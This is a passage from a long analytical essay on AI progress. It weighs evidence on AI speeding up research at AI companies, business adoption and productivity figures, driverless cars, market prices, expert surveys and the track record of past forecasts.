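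Coding agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The lower rate is a reason not to treat all programming as nearly automated.

Use of agents has grown enormously. By October, the average researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, at a median cost of $2,400 at list prices. But running time measures only effort, and much of the work still needs supervision. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

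The evidence about ideas matters more for TsviBT's argument. In OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas covered in the interviews, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that continues, it will become hard to argue that AI helps only with routine work. But improving pretraining is still far from finding a new foundation for intelligence.

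### Slow steps limit the whole

AI can make some tasks much faster and still speed up the whole job only a little. In a 100-hour research project, for example, it might make the coding ten times faster and the analysis four times faster but leave the time needed for everything else unchanged.

| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 50 | 5 |
| Analysing results | 20 | 5 |
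| Waiting for experiments | 20 | 20 |
| Deciding what to try | 10 | 10 |
| Whole project | 100 | 40 |

The project is 2.5 times faster. If AI could write the code instantly, the project would still take 35 hours, a speedup of less than three times. Waiting and deciding now take up three-quarters of the time, so further speedup depends mainly on shortening them. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

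This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. But they can use code that is now quick to write to replace some of the more time-consuming steps, for example by testing ten variants of an idea instead of spending days choosing the best one. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas.

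In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used the amount of code Anthropic produces to estimate how much this matters. If coding were half the work and every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would let the company complete at most twice as many projects and so produce at most twice as much code. But its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Either researchers are using code in place of other work, or much of the additional code is worth little.

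If all the code is as useful as before, a standard economic model gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research per person. Kwa's central estimate was lower, at 2.5, because AI helps less with the most important code. The true figure could be nearer 2 if AI writes more lines of code to do the same thing, as it did in an earlier METR experiment. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

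### Experiments need computing power

Faster researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With the same chips, 2.8 times as much labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed requires 3.5 times as much labour.

Events at OpenAI suggest that chips are scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra-class models, and within a week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run.

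However, Kwa says computing power triples every year, which by Greenblatt's formula would speed up research about 1.6-fold a year even if labour stayed the same. A developer also has to train a new model before benefiting from most discoveries, a delay that more chips may not remove. When the AI Futures Project added this step to its forecasting model in August, the estimated probability of very fast progress fell.

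Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts these limits and draws a more alarming conclusion, that if AI has doubled the pace of progress despite them, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. By Todd's figures, doubling the pace would turn twelvefold annual growth in effective computation into 144-fold growth. More computation would still supply a factor of four, so better algorithms would have to supply a factor of 36 instead of three, which is more than three years of algorithmic progress in one.

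Under Cotra's own assumptions, algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast. If labour and chips matter equally for that progress, labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten times because recent progress has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that AI made them about twelve times faster, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

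The calculation can also cast doubt on METR's estimate. Anyone who doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers ten times faster has reason to think that AI explains less of the acceleration, or that the acceleration is smaller. Less than four months before METR published its assessment, Kwa had estimated a speedup of 2.5 times. That figure covered coding alone, and the models improved in the meantime, but it is far below ten.

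### Returns to research effort

Whether the acceleration continues depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling in the efficiency of its software doubles the amount of research it can do in a given time. Progress then speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each one takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 months and just under 7. If each takes three times as much work, the next two take 18 and 27 months.

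Scarce chips make this condition stricter. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour without adding chips makes research only 1.46 times as fast. If each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the last, progress would slow slightly instead of speeding up.

Nobody has measured this factor well at a leading company. Estimates depend on how fast research effort has grown in the past, and James Fodor has criticised the usual figures for that growth. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence against an early slowdown, but the supporting analysis is among the material Anthropic removed.

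### Companies reporting on themselves

Nearly all these figures come from companies describing their own work, sometimes using their own models to judge it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of the share of research that AI leads, meaning that AI completes most of a task given a broad request and human supervision. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

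Staff surveys have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that an employee survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

A company may have reasons to exaggerate the speed-up, since investors like fast progress, but it may also have reasons to understate it. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI as a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, an unpublished version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)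 judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

METR took no payment for its assessment and kept control of its conclusions. But it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If these evaluators examined the withheld evidence separately and also concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration, outsiders would have much better grounds for believing it.

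## What business use and productivity figures show

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that AI is speeding up research at AI companies, but figures on how other businesses use AI are public. Some sceptics think these figures are enough to show that language models are not a forerunner of general intelligence. They argue that if the models were, companies would already be producing more with fewer people and making money from it. In late 2025 Bouchard wrote in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* that generative AI was not making a profit and could do little of financial value for business customers. Bouchard took this as a warning to anyone who expected AGI soon.

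The argument depends on the assumption that businesses turn a new ability into output soon after it appears. Two writers who also doubt that AI will suddenly transform the economy have made the best-known case against this assumption.

### Invention, application and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do so. They distinguish between inventing a method such as the language model, building products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption can require new habits, laws and ways of organising a company. A better model directly speeds up only the first of these.

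Factory owners gained little when they simply replaced steam engines with electric power. The large gains came roughly 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they trained and hired workers.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Hospitals have good reason to test the next such tool slowly, even if it is excellent.

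Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. Bouchard can't easily use it as support, because if businesses would be slow to adopt even an excellent model, slow adoption is poor evidence that the models are bad. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is close, and that small productivity gains in 2026 would be 90% likely if it were far off. If small gains would be only 10% likely with AGI close, seeing them should cut the estimate from 50% to 10%. If small gains would be 60% likely even with AGI close, the estimate should fall only to 40%.

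Some of the delay is due to the models themselves, though. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) suggested that companies struggling with AI may know something about its limits that the industry doesn't. An agent with 70% accuracy might solve the same 70% of tasks every time, and a business could safely hand it those tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, and someone would have to check all its work. Narayanan's team found that over about two years agents' accuracy rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

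He also thinks writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. On that estimate, even instant coding would raise an engineer's output by only half. Larger gains would require reorganising the work, which he expects to take decades and says has barely begun even in programming.

The two writers are further from the sceptics than their essay's title suggests. In a July interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan predicted that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, leaving them to figure out what to do next. In the keynote he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI improving itself. Even then, he does not expect all jobs to disappear suddenly, because new medicines, for example, would still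 need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They also announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards AI that improves itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

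### How many people use AI at work, and how much

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, but it now asks about any business function, so older figures aren't comparable. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. By December 2026 the figure was 25.0% (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026), which was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

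A count of businesses gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Surveys of workers give higher or lower figures depending on how much use they require to count someone as a user. The table combines the Census figures with results from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a Gallup study covered in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026), and a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults described in *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026).

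| Measure (United States) | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Kemp) | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| Workers who use AI for work at least monthly (Lazer and colleagues) | Summer 2026 | 45% |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly (Chalfant) | Reported October 2026 | 28% |
| Businesses that use AI (Lichtenberg) | Reported December 2026 | 25% |
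| Employees who use AI at work daily (Kemp) | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
| Workers who say AI saves them eight or more hours a week (Lazer and colleagues) | Summer 2026 | 9% |

AI can seem ubiquitous or unimportant depending on whether one quotes the 53% or the 9%. That 9% of workers accounts for more than half of all the hours saved. If each of them saves at least eight hours a week, their savings are equivalent to at least 43 minutes a week for every worker in the country, which is nearly 2% of a 40-hour week. Workers may overestimate their savings, and an hour saved adds to output only if they use it for more work.

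Most businesses that use AI do so narrowly. The Census working paper found that 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% use it only to help workers with their tasks. Such narrow use fits the description of language models as useful products, but it also fits the early stage of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which would look much the same even if the models were better.

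### Output, profits and pay

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), published in November, the economist Jason Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the AI boom to see how much it has added to the US economy. He estimated that building data centres raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the rise in share prices, which makes people spend more, brought the total to about 0.6%. These figures cover only spending, so they don't measure the value of the work AI does. They leave out any gains from workers using AI to produce more, and Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

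Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view of productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), mostly completed in June. They found that AI had small effects and attributed the recent improvement in US productivity to causes that probably predate generative AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The effect could have grown at those companies without changing the share, but the figure is still good evidence that most businesses have not worked out how to profit from AI.

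The most careful study of pay and hours is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), in which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed open to automation, including programming, accounting and journalism. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records and compared how pay and hours changed for people who did and didn't use chatbots. They found no significant effect in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The surveys date from late 2023 and late 2024, before companies had capable agents, so the findings don't cover the effects of those agents.

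Job cuts have been small too. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Employers announced a record 38,579 of these cuts in May 2026, but the monthly figure had fallen to 1,265 by October. Lichtenberg notes that the count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It can also include layoffs that AI didn't cause. Narayanan says the companies he and Kapoor examined were under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI.

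Goldman's economists think the larger cuts are still to come. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically saved layoffs due to automation for recessions. If they are doing so now, employment would remain steady for a while even if AI could already do much of the work. According to Narayanan, for example, AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, but their employment has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is always more to translate.

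Of these figures, the AI companies' own revenues have grown fastest. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Customers would be unlikely to pay that much for something with no practical use, so Bouchard's claim about business value now looks wrong. The claim about profit has held up better, since OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, partly on developing future models.

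### Driverless cars

In 2025 sceptics often cited driving, which is routine and needs no original ideas, as a job that AI still couldn't do. Bouchard argued that if AI couldn't drive, it had even less chance with science or management. Driverless taxis existed, but companies restricted them to chosen areas, adjusted their software to particular streets and kept staff ready to help remotely. Bouchard thought a good safety record proved little, because a parked car is perfectly safe, and said the obstacle was the technology, not regulation.

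Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company in the United States, has grown a great deal since then. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, about as far as an average American would drive in 20,000 years. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). By November they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

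On 11 November, however, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Someone who thinks AI fails in unfamiliar situations would have predicted this kind of mistake.

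The cars also still depend on people. When a Waymo car meets a situation its software can't handle, it can request help from remote staff, who advise it without steering. The number of staff hours per hour of driving would show how much labour the cars save. The company has automated nearly all the driving if one person supports fifty cars, but much less than the lack of drivers suggests if one person supports only two.

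Bouchard's inference that a system must handle novelty to do a job has therefore failed at least in part. A system that copes badly with unfamiliar situations can still do a routine job if a company limits where it works and sends the hard cases to people. This supports the readers who told Bouchard that automation needs less than AGI. It doesn't support a forecast that AGI is close, because a system that drives a taxi well can't also do accounting.

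The slow progress of driverless cars is also hard to apply to other work. *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts the two decades they needed with the hours AlphaZero took to master chess. AlphaZero could practise against itself millions of times at no risk, whereas a car company can test only as much as is safe at each stage. An AI that writes software or runs experiments on other AI models is usually closer to AlphaZero's situation. Kapoor and colleagues note that public resistance matters too, since some people oppose driverless cars even though they are safer than human drivers. California's decision was a regulatory obstacle that arose from a technical failure, so Bouchard's clean separation of regulatory and technical obstacles doesn't work here.

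### Stock and bond prices

Investors have strong reasons to predict AI's effects correctly, so some economists look for a forecast in market prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made the best-known argument of this kind in the forum post *AGI and the EMH* (2023), where EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what is publicly known. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today. So do people who expect AI to kill them. If many investors believed either, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

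*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

where *ρ* measures impatience, including the chance of dying, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Long-term rates were nowhere near that high, so the three concluded that markets did not expect such AI within the next 30 years.

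This argument works better against near-certainty about AGI than against a moderate probability of it. A 10% chance of 30% growth would raise the rate in this example by less than three percentage points, and ordinary causes such as government borrowing can also move rates by that much. Furman explains that the AI boom's spending on data centres also pushes interest rates up, whether or not anyone expects AGI, because it adds to demand when the economy has little spare capacity.

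More basically, prices reflect what investors believe, and investors may not have thought about AGI. Bouchard read every analyst report available and found that even the optimists expected ordinary improvements in office work, online shopping and customer support. If that is right, prices contain little information about AGI. A sceptic who thinks AI shares are in a bubble must also think investors are badly wrong about AI, and so can't treat them as a good authority on when AGI will come.

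High share prices don't support the case for AGI either. One reader of Bouchard's post thought markets implied at least a 10% chance of AGI, but another replied that models that made most office workers much more productive could justify the same prices.

### What would show up if AI were automating research

Adoption, revenue and profit figures are close to direct evidence of whether language models are useful to customers. They show that AI sells well and is valuable to a minority of heavy users, but that most companies have not yet profited from it.

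Forecasts that AGI is a few years away depend mainly on a few AI companies automating their own research, which would barely show up in national statistics. Suppose AI makes 10,000 researchers across those companies ten times as productive. They would still be fewer than one in 10,000 American workers. The Census survey would count each company as one business that uses AI. Productivity in the rest of the economy could stay flat until the companies released the results of their research.

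Business figures still affect such forecasts because they influence how much money companies can raise for AI. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that five large technology companies will invest more than $800 billion in 2026, exceeding the cash their businesses generate for the first time. They increasingly rely on lenders and outside investors, who will want to see customers paying for the results. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short to establish a trend. But if revenue stayed flat for a year or two, the companies would struggle to buy the chips that fast research needs, and forecasts that depend on those chips would need later dates.

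## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

People who can't judge the technical evidence can ask what most experts expect, or check whose earlier forecasts came true. Sceptics cite both. In October 2025, Bouchard wrote that around three-quarters of AI experts don't think scaling up language models will lead to AGI, and listed well-known predictions about AI that had failed.

### What the AAAI survey asked

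The three-quarters figure comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted of its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses. About two-thirds of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

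Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning but only 31% those on AI with a physical body, and AAAI warned that the second group was self-selected. The people who answered the AGI questions may also differ from the rest, though it is hard to guess in which direction.

The question is about a method and mentions no date. Someone who expected a new approach to produce AGI in 2028 could answer "very unlikely", and so could someone who expected AGI in 2200. Chollet and Byrnes would both agree with the 76%, although Chollet expects AGI within about five years. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that language models lack something important than that AGI is far off.

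It is also unclear what respondents counted as scaling. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and some respondents may have thought of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a new idea rather than as scaling. Many expected AGI to need older ideas too. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasons like a person. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists other gaps the panel identified, including long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory of past events.

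### Surveys that ask for dates

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the group assigns questions to respondents at random, and about 96% answer the ones they are given. Researchers can decline the survey, but they can't pick only the topics that interest them.

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation.

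| Forecast | Milestone | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI, defined by four conditions | 2033 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so the two milestones in the 2023 survey should arrive at about the same time. The 69-year gap between them suggests that many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording. The 13-year change in a single year also suggests unsettled views, although the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may explain some of it.

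Nearly 2,000 people have answered the AGI question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. As recently as 2020, the median forecast was 50 years away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the question's definition of AGI is too strict in one respect, because it requires skill with robots, and too lenient in others, because it requires neither long projects nor new scientific insights. In the year to February 2026, the median forecast moved two years later, even though AI did better on many tests than forecasters had expected.

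The Forecasting Research Institute runs the newest large panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It is surveying AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political and world events, every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely. Differences between them accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

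By spring 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

An early LEAP question shows how a survey can mislead. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The institute first presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, but the two can differ. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 30% likely and expects everyone to agree afterwards about what happened. The panelist then expects either almost everyone or almost no one to choose "rapid", with almost no one more likely, and might therefore answer "close to 0%" while believing the chance is 30%.

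After criticism on the EA Forum, the institute revised its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP*. Another objection was that even the slow scenario seemed close to AGI. It included AI that could plan and book a family holiday as well as a discerning travel agent, so panelists who expected less had no scenario to choose.

### How forecasts have turned out

In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A forecast that allowed six to eighteen months for whatever company leaders promised within six would have been quite accurate.

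| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
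| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 (the Navier-Stokes problem) |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in some period, the same rate of growth would take a score of 10% to 20%, but he tended to expect something closer to 12%.

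He underestimated some things, but his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Like most forecasters, he also correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics, and nearly everyone made it. The date of 2054 comes from AI Impacts' survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthroughs. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

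Some other forecasts were much closer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% and 82%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks (88% and 81%). The forecasters had to look only a year ahead, and people who join such surveys probably follow AI closely.

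Older results also vary with what was being forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament and found that language models did better than forecasters expected on several tests, with superforecasters' predictions furthest off. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes for accuracy had guessed too low on benchmarks but too high on computing power, numbers of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the experts "just right" overall. Forecasters have therefore underestimated AI most clearly on test scores, and less or not at all on its economic effects.

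### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made many predictions that its authors could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the preliminary figure to about 75%. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90% by Lifland and colleagues, and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

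A pace of 65% means that a change the scenario expected to take 13 months takes 20. OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had a leading company reach $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took six months, a third of the predicted pace. Its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

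The average depends on several choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, but across individual predictions the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as the curve their model should have produced, and 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. They were also grading their own predictions, although they published a spreadsheet of the results. They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule, such as the one that assistants for tasks like ordering food would struggle to find users.

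In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. If everything after April 2025 takes longer by the same factor, that period would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, or between about August 2027 and November 2028 at 75%. In February 2026 the authors expected it somewhat later, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. The grades for 2025 don't test the most important predictions, which are about what happens once AI does most of the research.

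At least one of the scenario's authors expected a pace below 100%. In a reply to the LessWrong post *My AI Predictions for 2027*, this author put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about a four-in-five chance that reality would be slower.

### Hinton on radiology and Amodei on code

Bouchard's list of failed predictions includes one made in 2016 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Bouchard says Hinton predicted that AI would automate all radiology jobs by 2021. Hinton actually said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. This was a claim about skill, and the conclusion he drew from it about jobs was badly wrong. Nine years later, Bouchard found no sign that AI would soon replace radiologists, and the number of radiology jobs had been rising.

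The second example is more disputed. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. After the first deadline passed, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with.

Bouchard argued that the original prediction was not limited to Anthropic's code, and that if Amodei had meant it that way, he could simply have said he was right. Another forum reader had understood Amodei to mean Anthropic from the start, because he introduced the prediction with the words "what we are finding". Bouchard also noted that when Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, pressed him, Amodei's fuller remarks showed that AI was not writing 90% of the code even across Anthropic.

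Amodei was wrong on the broad reading, which is the more natural one. On the narrow reading he was roughly right, but then the prediction mattered far less for the rest of the economy. He did not predict on either reading that programmers would disappear within a year, and he said in the same answer that people would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it, which would make them more productive until AI learned those tasks too.

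### The sceptics' own predictions

Ruthenis published *A Bear Case*, parts of which are specific enough to score, in the same month as Amodei's prediction. The table also includes predictions from Bouchard's forum posts.

| Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models will probably beat FrontierMath (Ruthenis) | End of 2025 | Failed: 40.7% at the time |
| Other views of AI progress will lose their plausibility (Ruthenis) | End of 2025 | Failed |
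| Models up to GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements (Ruthenis) | 2029 | Failed with GPT-6 Astra, on the plain reading |
| Language models will be useful tools, with no AGI or broadly capable agents built on them (Ruthenis) | 2030s | Not yet due |
| AGI is roughly 5 to 15 years away (Ruthenis) | 2030–2040 | Not yet due |
| AGI will not exist on 1 January 2030 (Bouchard) | 2030 | Not yet due |
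| The chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is under 0.1% (Bouchard) | End of 2032 | Not yet due |

Ruthenis expected too much of AI too soon on FrontierMath, though he allowed that the test might last for years. He could defend his forecast about GPT-6 by saying that he meant models made with 1,000 to 10,000 times more computation, and that Astra's gains came largely from other kinds of training. But he also doubted that those kinds of training would achieve much.

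Several of his predictions have no deadline. He expected reports of AI innovating on its own to turn out to be misleading or selective, and the hundreds of proofs in OpenAI's October release refute that for mathematics. He expected reinforcement learning to help little with work that no program can check, and the evidence so far mostly supports him. He also doubted that longer reasoning would lead to AI "solving" mathematics, but added that if it did, the rest of his predictions might fail. He didn't define "solving", but OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, followed by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, comes close enough that, by his own rule, his predictions for the 2030s deserve less confidence than they did in March 2025.

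Ruthenis gave no probabilities for the separate claims, so a failed claim could mean he was overconfident or only unlucky. Commenters gave the overall picture a probability of between 60% and 80%.

Bouchard's undated predictions have done worse. A model has learned to play unfamiliar video games, though simple ones, and models have produced new ideas in mathematics. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* predicts a crash in AI companies' valuations, which has not happened. In the October 2025 discussion, a reader offered to bet "a lot of money" that models would combine results from the literature into proofs of open problems within two years, and they did so in one.

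*My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that at the end of 2027 AI will still be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident. If mathematics counts as science, this prediction has already failed. The *AI 2027* author who replied to the post had agreed with it, so a forecaster who expected AGI soon made the same mistake as the sceptic.

By the same standard, both sides made forecasts that clearly failed. Hinton and Amodei were wrong about how soon AI would change a profession or an industry, while the sceptics mainly misjudged what the models would be able to do.

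### How much a track record can show

These scores rest on fewer independent tests than they seem to. One improvement in training can raise results in mathematics, programming and time horizons together, so a forecaster who missed that improvement is wrong on all of them at once. If every pair of *n* outcomes has a correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

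independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth about 1.8 independent questions and a hundred are worth about 2. Todd's table may therefore mostly record a single surprise, that the faster trend which began in 2024 continued.

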